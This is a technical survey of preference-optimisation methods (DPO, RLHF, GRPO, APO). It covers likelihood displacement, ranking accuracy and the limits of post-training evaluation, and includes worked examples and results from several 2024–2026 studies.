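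The filtered dataset keeps 5% of the 370 pairs, or about 18. That is less than one batch of 32, so a single pass makes roughly one gradient update instead of a dozen. Some of the benefit could therefore come from training less, although that cannot explain why the refusal rate rose. The comparison doesn't include a run on 18 randomly chosen pairs, which would have been a useful control. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept.

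The gold runs differ from the others in learning rate as well as data, with a rate five times lower. Their preferred responses came from other models, and the models being trained may have given those responses a low probability initially, which leaves more room for it to rise.

### Benign and harmful displacement

In the last row of the table, displacement happened and the model became safer. The preferred responses of the filtered runs lost a great deal of probability, but the models refused more often. Much of the lost probability must have gone to other refusals. In the SFT runs, the preferred responses became more likely, but the refusal rate improved less.

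A falling log-probability is a poor measure of harm. In one run of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the log-probability fell by 48.1 and refusals collapsed, while in another it fell by 27.7 and refusals improved. A developer who monitored only the log-probabilities would have seen only that one fall was larger than the other.

Telling the two cases apart requires reading what the model now writes. This is simple when responses fall into two clear classes, which is why Razin and colleagues chose refusals and one-word answers. For an open-ended request, such as a summary or a plan, a response that gains probability may be slightly better than the preferred one in some respects and slightly worse in others. They leave it to future work to determine where the probability goes in such settings.

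They expect displacement to be benign in much general-purpose training, because developers have used DPO successfully to improve how well models follow instructions. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because a model can improve on average while getting worse on a small class of prompts, which an average benchmark score would not reveal.

### How well models rank the pairs

In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested whether preference-trained models give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. They call the share of pairs for which a model does this its ranking accuracy. They measured it for 16 open models on six preference datasets, using 1,000 examples from each.

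Most models trained with DPO or RLHF ranked fewer than 60% of response pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. On pairs from AlpacaFarm, for example, Llama 2 7B Chat ranked 40% correctly. One reason is that preferred responses are often longer, which makes them less probable. When Chen and colleagues corrected for length by taking the average log-probability per token, the figure rose to 53%.

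Two of the datasets have more than two responses per prompt, and an answer counted as correct only if the model ranked all of them in the right order. On UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, random guessing would be right about 4% of the time, and the models were right 1% to 4% of the time. These figures are not comparable with the others. Most models exceeded 90% on a synthetic dataset after the correction for length.

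Their appendix also makes it possible to compare two models before and after DPO:

| Model | Anthropic's helpfulness data | Synthetic dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B, before DPO | 51.8% | 94.3% |
| Tulu 2 7B, after DPO | 51.4% | 94.4% |
| Zephyr 7B, before DPO | 49.5% | 94.3% |
| Zephyr 7B, after DPO | 50.9% | 95.1% |

These accuracies are corrected for length. With 1,000 examples, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so DPO made no detectable difference on the helpfulness data. The models may not have been trained on either dataset. Chen and colleagues calculate that perfect optimisation on accurate data would typically raise the accuracy of models like these above 90% on AlpacaFarm.

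One experiment tracked how models ranked the training pairs as DPO trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on the helpfulness data. The loss fell steadily, but when Pythia 2.8B reached its lowest loss on held-out data, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs it had initially ranked wrongly. DPO mostly widened the margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

Chen and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. Let c be the log-probability of the rejected response minus that of the preferred one, both under the reference model. The trained model ranks the pair correctly exactly when

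$$L_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

Suppose the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −60 to y and −40 to z, so c is 20, and let β be 0.1. The loss starts at 0.69. If training raises y to −55 and lowers z to −45, the loss falls to 0.31, but z is still more likely. The ranking becomes correct only when the loss reaches 0.13.

In this example, the update satisfied monotonicity for the two responses, but the model still ranked them incorrectly. Monotonicity only requires each response's probability to move in the right direction, which doesn't guarantee that the preferred response ends up more probable than the other, as ranking accuracy requires.

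In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the preferred response often remained more likely than the rejected one after displacement. Ranking accuracy, whether high or low, therefore doesn't show whether displacement has occurred.

In the training runs, some pairs that the reference model ranked correctly ended up in the wrong order. The margin itself must have fallen below zero for these pairs, so pairwise monotonicity failed between the start and end of training. This does not contradict the theorems about pairwise monotonicity, because training on the other pairs in the dataset changed the same parameters.

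Chen and colleagues also had Pythia 2.8B answer 500 prompts at various points in its DPO training, and used GPT-4 to judge how often its answers beat a baseline's. Early on, this win rate and the ranking accuracy rose together. Later, as the model's parameters moved further from the reference model's, the ranking accuracy kept improving but the win rate declined, even though the loss on held-out data was still falling.

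Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the margins too far damages the general writing ability a model acquires before preference training. Displacement would produce the same symptom if the lost probability went to poor responses. They did not track which responses gained probability, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Newer models and deployed systems

Bareilles and colleagues (2025) present their experiment, the most recent of the three, as a replication. They confirm on Llama 3.1 and 3.2 that the scores of preferred responses can fall, but they do not repeat the refusal experiment.

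All the models in these three studies date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest has 8 billion parameters. The fall from 74.4% to 33.4% comes from one of these models and one small dataset, so it is not an estimate for 2026 models. Training data have also changed. In the Olmo 3 recipe that Lambert describes, the preferred response comes from a much stronger model than the rejected one. If Razin and colleagues are right that more similar responses cause more displacement, such pairs should cause less of it than two refusals from the same model.

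None of the three studies traces a failure of a deployed model to displacement. Razin and colleagues started from released models but found the damage in copies they had trained themselves, and they say they do not claim that such failures occur universally.

To establish such a link, an investigator would need the model from before and after preference training, along with the preference pairs used in training. Ideally, they would also repeat the training without the suspect pairs, since refusals can drop for other reasons. Razin and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary fine-tuning on seemingly harmless examples also made models less safe. Developers of fully open models can publish everything this investigation requires, but only the company that developed a closed model could investigate it this way.

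## Whether RLHF with a separate reward model has the same problem

In RLHF, either stage of training can make a preferred response less likely. Training the reward model on a comparison can change it in the wrong way, or training the language model can lower the response's probability even though its reward is correct.

### Rewards that move the wrong way

Bareilles and colleagues point out that RLHF's reward model is to some extent linear, because the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding. If the embeddings are fixed, the results for linear scores apply, so a win for y over z can lower y's reward even as y's margin over z grows. In the earlier example with embeddings (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), one win for the first response over the second lowered the first response's score to −0.5, while the third response's score stayed at 0.

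The third response's reward rises relative to the preferred one's, and this error carries over to the language model. Lowering all the rewards equally would be harmless, because Z(x) would absorb the change. A weaker KL penalty magnifies the error. If all three responses start with probability 0.33, the exact RLHF solution gives the preferred response a probability of 0.31 when β = 1 and only 0.007 when β = 0.1.

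Bareilles and colleagues tracked models trained with DPO, so neither their experiment nor their theory gives a rate for separate reward models. The formula for one gradient step suggests that the example may be untypical. Suppose training changes only the weights of the reward model's last layer, and let h_y and h_z be the embeddings of the two responses. The gradient of each reward is then the response's embedding, and the reward of y can fall only if h_z is longer than h_y. Llama models rescale the last hidden vector to a standard length before the output layer, although learned weights for each coordinate then make the lengths differ somewhat. The reward of y should therefore fall less often in such models than in the example.

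Even when all the embeddings have the same length, a third response can gain more reward than the preferred one. Suppose the embeddings of y, z and w have length 1 and point at angles of 0°, 30° and −60°. With c = 1, favouring y over z raises the reward of y and lowers that of z by 0.13 each, but it raises the reward of w by 0.50. If each response starts with probability 0.33 and β = 1, the probability of y again drops to 0.31.

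Developers usually train the embeddings too. If we treat h_y and h_z as free parameters, as Razin and colleagues treat a language model's hidden embedding, a small step adds c‖u‖² to the reward of y, so only the change to the shared weights u can lower that reward. By contrast, Razin and colleagues prove that when DPO trains on one pair of single-token responses, the preferred token can become less likely only if the hidden embedding that both tokens share changes. In a real reward model, the same layers produce both h_y and h_z, so training those layers can also lower the reward of y.

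### A perfect reward model

Suppose the reward model makes no mistakes and the language model reaches the exact solution from the first section. There are three possible responses, and β is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0.6 | 2 | 4.43 | 0.856 |
| y | 0.2 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.105 |
| z | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.039 |

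The fourth column adds up to Z = 5.18, and dividing it by Z gives the last column. Raters prefer y to z, yet the probability of y falls from 0.20 to about 0.11. The ratio of y's probability to z's rises from 1 to 2.7, as it should, but w is better than both and gets most of the probability.

To find out which responses gain, divide the exact solution by the reference probability and take logarithms:

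$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

The left side is positive exactly when

$$r(x,y) > \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example the threshold is log 5.18, or 1.64, so only w gains probability. The threshold always lies between the average reward of the reference model's responses, here 1.4, and the highest reward, here 2. It approaches the average as β grows and the highest reward as β shrinks. A response with a reward below the reference model's average therefore loses probability at any β, however many comparisons it wins against worse responses.

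The rejected response can also gain probability. If w had a reward of −2 instead of 2, the threshold would be −0.19, and the new probabilities would be about 0.66 for y, 0.24 for z and 0.10 for w. Both y and z become more likely because probability shifts away from w.

These comparisons are with the reference model. Comparing training with and without the data favouring y over z gives a different answer. Suppose that, without that data, the reward model would have given both a reward of 0.5. The probability of y would then have been 0.065, so the data raised it to 0.105. In general, if the reward of y rises, that of z falls and the others stay the same, the exact solution makes y more likely and z less likely. Any failure of monotonicity relative to training without the data must therefore come from the reward model or from training that does not reach the exact solution.

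A developer should also want the probability of y to fall, since this raises the average reward from 1.4 to 1.82. DPO trained only on the pair y and z does not reward moving probability to w in this way, because its loss depends on the ratio of y's probability to z's and would be the same whether w were an excellent answer or a dangerous one.

### The claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the equivalence suggested by DPO's derivation holds only if the exact RLHF solution gives the preferred response in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one. They argue that this assumption often fails in practice, so what is true of one method may not be true of the other.

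For a pair with reward difference Δr, the solution satisfies

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(z \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

If z is 20 times as likely as y under the reference model, the first term on the right is −3. With Δr = 1 and β = 1, the left side is −2, so z is still about 7 times as likely as y after perfect RLHF. Yang and colleagues say that in such cases RLHF reaches the best compromise between reward and KL penalty, while DPO keeps pushing the margin wider. They add that DPO can stall before y becomes more likely than z, because its gradient weakens as the margin grows. With β = 0.1 and a log-ratio that starts at −47, the factor scaling the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.009 by the time the two responses are equally likely.

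Their theorem states that the two objectives are equivalent if and only if the assumption holds for every pair. The proof does not establish this, because its two halves assume different labels. One half treats verdicts as random, with y winning as often as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The other treats y as the winner every time. The example shows what happens if we keep the labels the same:

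- If y wins 73% of the comparisons, which is the Bradley–Terry rate for Δr = 1, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 1. DPO and RLHF then agree on the ratio of y to z, even though z remains more likely and the assumption fails.
- If y wins every time, DPO pushes the ratio towards infinity. It then disagrees with RLHF even when the reference model already prefers y and the assumption holds.

The two methods differ here in whether the labels record how often y wins. Yang and colleagues accept in an appendix that DPO's algebra is valid whichever response the RLHF solution prefers.

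Their measurements are still informative. In a preference dataset built for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 45.5% of pairs violated the assumption at β = 0.1. The reference model's log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.7, while Δr/β averaged only 0.20. Δr therefore averaged 0.02, which under Bradley–Terry means y would win 50.5% of the time. The rewards were probably on a different scale, so the exact figure of 45.5% means little. But even if the reward differences were 50 times as large, they would shift the log-ratios by only 10 on average, so many pairs would still violate the assumption. Response length may explain much of the spread in log-ratios, because a longer response has a lower probability.

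Yang and colleagues also deliberately degraded the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, which raised the share of violations to between 53% and 60%. Starting from these models, DPO won 15% to 17% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat responses, after a correction for length, while their own modified loss won 24% to 28%. The tests show that DPO has trouble with a poor reference model, but they leave open whether RLHF with a separate reward model would have less trouble, because Yang and colleagues did not run it.

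The violations concern ranking, not monotonicity. In the example, RLHF improved the ratio of y to z from 1/20 to 1/7, but the ranking stayed wrong because the reference model favoured z so strongly. Chen and colleagues found this problem in DPO, and the formula shows that exact RLHF has it too.

### When the model cannot express the solution

The exact solution also assumes that the language model can assign any probabilities to responses. Real models can't, because they have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this limits the reward functions DPO can fit. Each setting of the parameters implies a reward for every response, β log(π/π_ref), and only some reward functions can be produced this way. If the true reward is one of them, minimising the DPO loss on unlimited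 data recovers the RLHF solution. If it isn't, minimising the loss gives the reward function that best fits the comparisons, and the result depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

They give an example with three responses, a, b and c, whose probabilities are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, where θ is the only parameter. Raising the probability of a therefore lowers that of b. Each probability starts at one third. Suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between a and c. The table gives the results for β = 10.

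| Response | True reward | Start | DPO | RLHF with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| b | 3 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| c | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

DPO fits the preference for a over c by lowering the probability of b, although b is the best response. The average reward falls from 2 to 1.97. RLHF takes b's reward into account, so it moves θ the other way and raises the average to 2.02. If most comparisons were between a and b instead, DPO would also move θ in the right direction. Noisy labels, scarce data and poor optimisation cannot explain DPO's failure, because the example assumes unlimited Bradley–Terry data and an exact minimum.

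Gopalan and colleagues point out that RLHF with an accurate reward model can never lower the average reward, since keeping the starting model incurs no KL penalty. But it can still lower the probability of a good response. If a, b and c have rewards of 1, 0 and 1.1 in the same one-parameter model, the RLHF optimum at β = 1 raises the probability of a at the expense of b, and the probability of c falls from 0.33 to 0.31 even though c has the highest reward. No response is better than c, so this fall is due entirely to the model's limitations.

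The comparison with DPO also assumes that the reward model scores b accurately, even though raters almost never compared b with anything. If the reward model had the same limitation as the language model, so that b's reward was always minus a's and c's was zero, it would fit the comparisons by giving b a negative reward. RLHF would then make the same mistake as DPO. RLHF's advantage therefore depends on its reward model generalising better than the language model's implicit rewards.

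Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Lin and others, which found that DPO's implicit rewards generalise significantly worse than separate reward models when the data change. One possible reason is that, in DPO's gradients, the coefficients that multiply the similarities between hidden embeddings can be negative. If "Yes" and "Sure" are the only two options and equally likely, the coefficient between them is −0.5, so changes to the output matrix that favour "Yes" count against "Sure". In a reward model's last layer the coefficient is always 1, whatever words the responses use. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) includes a similar calculation for a reward model that takes a response and outputs "Yes" or "No". There the coefficient for the preferred response is between 0 and 2, so it is never negative either.

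### Displacement in policy-gradient training

In practice developers approximate the RLHF solution with policy-gradient methods, which sample responses from the model and adjust their probabilities according to reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, works as follows:

1. The model generates a group of responses to one prompt.
2. A reward model or an automatic check scores each response.
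3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
4. Training makes every token of a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to its size.

PPO, by contrast, trains an additional network to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO also limits how far one update can change the probabilities.

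In the example with a perfect reward model, a large group would have an average reward of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The advantages of w, y and z would be 0.75, −0.5 and −1.75, so GRPO would lower y's probability from the start, which agrees with the exact solution.

A response with a positive advantage can also lose probability, as Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They studied maths questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which makes GRPO amount to preference optimisation between the correct and the wrong responses. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58.

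The researchers tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They generated eight responses to each question and kept only questions with both correct and wrong responses. For each of these, they made a single GRPO update and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct responses. They then restored the original model so that no other question could affect the result. With DeepSeek-1.5B, correct responses became less likely on a sizeable share of the questions. With the two Qwen models, the likelihood of correct responses rose very little on many questions.

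Deng and colleagues call this lazy likelihood displacement. Their definition covers small increases as well as falls, and only the falls violate monotonicity.

The cause resembles the one in DPO. Many of the wrong responses were nearly right. For example, a wrong response to a question about how many odd numbers are among the primes below 30 follows the correct method but leaves out 29 at the end. GRPO penalises every token of that response, including the correct steps it shares with the correct responses. Deng and colleagues extended the theory of Razin and colleagues to groups and derived a score from the similarity of hidden embeddings. Of the 15 questions with the smallest gains, 75% were also among the 15 with the highest scores, compared with 26% to 32% for a random ranking.

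Removing the penalty on wrong responses often made the likelihood of correct ones rise several times as much. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes the same contrast. But Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained without the penalty averaged 39.8% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for ordinary GRPO. The model also learns something useful from the penalties that hold back correct responses, so a small gain in likelihood is not in itself a sign of bad training.

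GRPO samples its responses from the model in training, so these results are further evidence that on-policy data do not prevent displacement. Fresh samples could in principle correct this, since a bad response that gains probability will appear in later groups and receive a low reward. A test of one update cannot show whether this correction happens. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), which studies models trained to answer questions with a search engine, suggests that it sometimes doesn't. The paper describes a "death spiral" in which long, improbable wrong attempts dominate the updates. In one case, the correct attempt made a single search and then gave the right answer, while the wrong one began with a long passage of unlikely reasoning.

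Deng and colleagues based the reward on whether answers were correct rather than on a learned reward model's scores. The algorithm handles both kinds of reward the same way, but their experiment doesn't measure how often RLHF on human preferences lowers the probability of a highly rewarded response.

### Which results carry over

| Result for DPO | Reward model | Training the language model on rewards |
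|---|---|---|
| Favouring y over z raises the margin | holds under the same conditions as for DPO | holds for the exact solution, but can fail if the model cannot express it |
| The score or probability of y can fall because y and z share parameters | can happen | happens in GRPO |
| Minimising the loss ignores responses outside the data | also true, so their rewards depend on generalisation | not true, because the model samples and scores new responses |
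| Unanimous verdicts push the margin towards infinity | also true | not true for finite rewards, because the KL penalty stops the growth |

Razin and colleagues ran their refusal experiment only with DPO and IPO, and RLHF might have done better. A language model that began to comply with dangerous requests would generate compliant answers during training, and a good reward model would give them low rewards. But most of the pairs in that experiment consisted of two refusals. A reward model fitted only to such pairs would learn which refusals raters prefer, but its data would contain no evidence that complying is worse.

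## Whether non-monotone updates are a reason to distrust alignment training

Bareilles and colleagues think that violations of monotonicity "erode trust in the training procedure", and that they may give annotators a reason to misreport what they prefer. They do not spell out how a falling probability leads to distrust. With the results so far, the argument could run like this:

1. A judgement that y is better than z is a reason to make y more likely.
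2. Common preference losses do not ensure that y becomes more likely.
3. The lost probability can go to responses that nobody compared.
4. The loss, the margin and the pairwise accuracy do not reveal this.
5. So a successful training run on good data is not by itself evidence that the model's behaviour improved.

The conclusion is too strong as it stands, but a weaker version holds for behaviour that nobody tests.

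### When the preferred response is not good

The better of two responses can still be poor. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) imagine a dataset whose preferred responses tend to score 8 out of 10 and whose rejected ones tend to score 6. If the model already writes responses worth 9, making the preferred ones more likely could make it worse. This can easily happen in practice, because about 80% of the preferred responses in UltraFeedback come from models that rank below Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes.

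Their remedy, anchored preference optimisation (APO), lets the developer choose which way the probabilities should move. If r_y and r_z are the DPO scores of the two responses, the two main versions are

$$L_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_y) + \sigma(r_z), \qquad L_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_y) - \sigma(r_y - r_z)$$

APO-zero pushes the preferred response y up and the rejected response z down, which suits data where y is better than the model's own responses. APO-down suits data where y is worse, because it pushes both down, but z further. The strength of each push depends on the slope of the sigmoid, which is steepest at zero, where it is 0.25. Both scores start at zero, so APO-down's two terms initially push y with equal force in opposite directions, and only z gets a net push. If the margin reaches 1 while r_y is still near zero, the upward push on y has weakened to 0.20 and the downward push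 is still 0.25, so the net push on y is downward.

These pushes act on the scores, but the responses share parameters, so an update can still move a score the opposite way. At the start of training, APO-zero pushes y up and z down with equal force, so its first step has the same direction as DPO's and lowers r_y whenever a small DPO step would. The upward push also weakens as r_y falls below zero, and is only 0.045 when r_y is −3.

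D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built preference pairs for 32,000 prompts in four ways and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each set. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points averaged over 18 checkpoints, on the June and August 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers.

| Source of the pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' responses, mostly weaker than Llama's | −0.7, +2.9 | −2.0, +1.3 | +0.6, +3.5 |
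| Two of Llama's own responses | +0.6, +2.7 | 0.0, +2.2 | +1.6, +3.1 |
| Llama's response and a stronger model's light revision of it | −1.7, +2.8 | +2.9, +4.4 | −5.2, −3.6 |
| Llama's response and a stronger model's own answer | −6.9, −4.4 | −2.7, −12.0 | −12.5, +0.2 |

The results support the objection where the difference in quality was clear. APO-down did best when the preferred responses were mostly worse than Llama's, and APO-zero did best when they were improved versions of Llama's. For pairs of Llama's own responses, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero, which produced the best single checkpoint, although APO-down's checkpoints were better on average. When the preferred response was a stronger model's own answer, ordinary fine-tuning on that answer beat all the preference losses. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that those pairs differed in too many irrelevant ways.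 Scores also varied a lot between the two versions of the benchmark, so differences of a point or two mean little.

A judgement that y is better than z is therefore a reason to make y more likely only if y is at least as good as what the model would otherwise write. This fits the earlier example of a perfect reward model, where y rightly lost probability to a better response.

But the argument needs only the weaker premise that preferring y to z is never a reason to move probability to something worse than y. The objection from relative quality does not apply to this premise. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct began to comply with dangerous requests after training on pairs of refusals, no preference in those pairs supported the change.

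### An averaging argument for falling probabilities

A different defence is that training has to lower log-probabilities on average. Take the log of each response's new probability divided by its old one, and average it over responses sampled from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

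The KL divergence between the reference model and the trained model is positive unless the two agree, so any change from the reference model lowers the average log-probability of the reference model's samples. Developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred responses before DPO and use the result as the reference model. The preferred responses then resemble samples from the reference model, so we should expect their log-probabilities to fall too.

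The identity is correct, but a preferred response is not a typical sample. The three responses from the first section have reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 2 and 0. Suppose the model reaches the exact RLHF solution with β = 1, and a judge picks the higher-reward response from two drawn from the reference model. If both draws give the same response, it counts once as preferred and once as rejected.

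| Response | Change in log-probability | Share of all samples | Share of preferred | Share of rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | −0.33 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Reward 2 | +0.67 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Reward 0 | −1.33 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Average change | | −0.23 | +0.14 | −0.60 |

The average over all samples falls by 0.23, as the identity requires. But the preferred responses gain 0.14 on average, because the judge picks the best response more often than the reference model generates it. The rejected responses fall by enough to produce the overall decrease.

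The general formula is short. If q is the distribution that the preferred responses come from, their average change is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

This is positive whenever training brings the model closer to q. A fall is unavoidable only if the reference model already matches q exactly, which fine-tuning on preferred responses does not achieve. For a training set with one preferred response per prompt, the first term is −log π_ref(y | x), which allows a rise of up to 44.6 for the 200-token response in the first section.

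The averaging argument therefore explains why a fall is unsurprising after fine-tuning on preferred responses. It does not show that the fall is harmless, because the identity also holds for a model that gets worse.

### What a missing guarantee is worth

The claim that common losses do not guarantee that y's probability rises is the best supported of the five. One could still object that hardly any method for training neural networks comes with guarantees, and that few people distrust supervised fine-tuning for that reason.

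A small enough supervised fine-tuning step on a response y cannot lower y's log-probability. A step of size η on −log π(y) moves the parameters along g_y, the gradient of log π(y), and changes log π(y) by about η‖g_y‖², which cannot be negative. Training on other examples can still lower it. In a DPO step, the push against the rejected response z contributes −g_y · g_z, which can make the total change negative. Because this weakness comes from learning by contrast, it is a fair criticism of preference losses in particular.

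The more serious objection is that a possible failure may still be uncommon. In Razin and colleagues' experiments with short DPO runs, preferred responses became more likely in many groups of pairs. How far to trust a model depends more on the rate of harmful failures than on whether a theorem rules them out, and the experiments so far don't give that rate for ordinary training.

### How much probability is at stake

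*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a response that was not part of a comparison can gain probability. Suppose a model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and is trained on one judgement that B is better than A. No term in the DPO loss keeps the total probability of A and B at 0.7. If A falls to 0.2 and B to 0.25, B has become more likely relative to A, as intended, but C has risen to 0.55.

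With only three responses, one of them can lose a lot of probability. But if a 200-token response with a probability of 4 × 10⁻²⁰ becomes a thousand times less likely, it frees less than 4 × 10⁻²⁰, which is too little to explain any visible change in what the model writes. The premise about lost probability is therefore misleading for whole responses. The change in the parameters can still do harm, because it also alters choices between single tokens, where much more probability can shift.

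Im and colleagues measured how DPO changed each token's log-probability for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. Most changes lay between −2.5 and +2.5, but the largest fall within a response was typically around 10, which makes that token about 22,000 times less likely. A few outlier tokens therefore account for much of the displacement. They think this explains how DPO can improve a model's answers while making the preferred responses less likely.

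Whether that is reassuring depends on how likely those tokens were to begin with. If a token had a probability of 0.001, dropping it barely changes what the model writes. If it had a probability of 0.9, the model now writes something else in the nine cases out of ten where it would have used that token. Im and colleagues note that unlikely tokens dominate the gradient, which suggests that many of the outliers are harmless. But a single likely token, such as "cannot" or "can", can determine whether the model refuses or complies. The size of the fall therefore does not show whether displacement is benign or catastrophic in Razin and colleagues' sense.

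### What the training curves reveal

The usual measurements do provide some information. Im and colleagues trained three models with several losses and reported, for each, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response got the higher score. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are below. The win rate is how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, and the last column is the average score on seven tests of knowledge and common sense.

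| Training | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Win rate | Average change on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 18.8% | 0 |
| DPO | 74.7% | 21.7% | −3.3 |
| DPO with SFT term | 37.7% | 4.1% | +0.5 |
| DPOP | 61.9% | 15.9% | +1.4 |
| N-DPO | 77.2% | 25.0% | +3.0 |

DPOP adds a term meant to keep the preferred response at least as likely as it was under the reference model, and N-DPO adds one that holds the pair's total length-corrected probability steady. Training with the two low-accuracy losses made Llama's chat answers worse, while training with the two high-accuracy losses improved them. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have picked the right model for chat.

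The premise still holds because similar curves can accompany very different results. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities and scores of 100 held-out pairs from each of their datasets. The curves looked very similar for the two datasets whose preferred responses came from a stronger model, one containing light revisions and the other independently written answers. Yet the best APO-zero checkpoint gained 7.7 points on the June version of MixEval-Hard when trained on the revisions and lost 1.7 when trained on the independent answers. Training widened the margins in both cases. Most of the differences it reinforced in the revisions were improvements, but many differences between the independently written answers probably had nothing to do with quality.

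Margins can also grow for too long. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) found that very large margins were associated with worse answers, especially with DPO and IPO after 1,000 steps. They propose monitoring two warning signs based on next-token probabilities.

Pairwise accuracy is therefore useful evidence of average quality on prompts like those in the data, but it doesn't measure what happened to responses that appear in none of the pairs.

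### What tests after training cover

The best reply to the argument's conclusion is that developers also test the finished model's behaviour, and these tests work however the probabilities changed. They are good at finding large failures that somebody thought to look for. For example, Razin and colleagues saw refusals fall on a test set of only about 65 prompts, so any reasonable test of refusals would detect the fall.

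Tests on a sample of prompts are much weaker at detecting rare failures than common ones. Shi and colleagues evaluated their models on 433 prompts, which is plenty for comparing average quality. But if a failure affects one prompt in 1,000, a random sample of 433 has a 65% chance of missing it. Even if all 433 answers are fine, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.7% at the 95% confidence level.

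The choice of prompts limits them further. Shi and colleagues asked for code, step-by-step reasoning, answers to questions and texts of a set length, and tested factual recall separately. Im and colleagues tested chat, common sense and knowledge, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used similar benchmarks. These tests are suitable for judging whether a loss produces a better assistant, but a model that had started to comply with dangerous requests could do well on all of them.

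Whether a training run improved a model's behaviour can also depend on which test a developer cares about. In Im and colleagues' experiments, DPO raised the length-corrected win rate of all three models. The rate rose from 18.2% to 23.7% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 4.5% to 9.0% for OLMo-7B-SFT, and the table shows the gain for Llama. But DPO also lowered each model's average on the seven benchmarks, by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

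The gains in chat are a reason to soften the conclusion. All three DPO runs went smoothly, and all three models gave better chat answers afterwards. A smooth run is therefore some evidence of improvement on the kind of task the data cover, but poor evidence about other tasks and rare prompts.

### Whether higher likelihood means better answers

A fall in the likelihood of preferred responses would be a bad sign in itself if better answers always came with a higher likelihood. Shi and colleagues tested this by training two Cohere models, the 7- and 35-billion-parameter versions of Command R, with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. They used UltraFeedback and a second dataset of more than 100,000 pairs, and tried six settings for each loss. They then used a separate reward model to compare the trained models' answers with those of models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

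Models that gave preferred responses a higher likelihood did not reliably produce better answers. A curve with one bend fitted the relation between likelihood and win probability better than a straight line, with errors about a quarter smaller for both model sizes. Models with a higher likelihood for preferred responses tended to recall facts better, while a slightly lower likelihood tended to go with more varied output, which Shi and colleagues connect with better answers to new prompts. Models that combined a high likelihood for preferred responses with a low likelihood for rejected ones did not always give the best answers.

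This evidence has limits. A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as a line, although a quarter is a large improvement. Many of the points come from successive checkpoints of the same runs, so they are not independent. The judge was a reward model, which may share the biases of models trained on comparisons.

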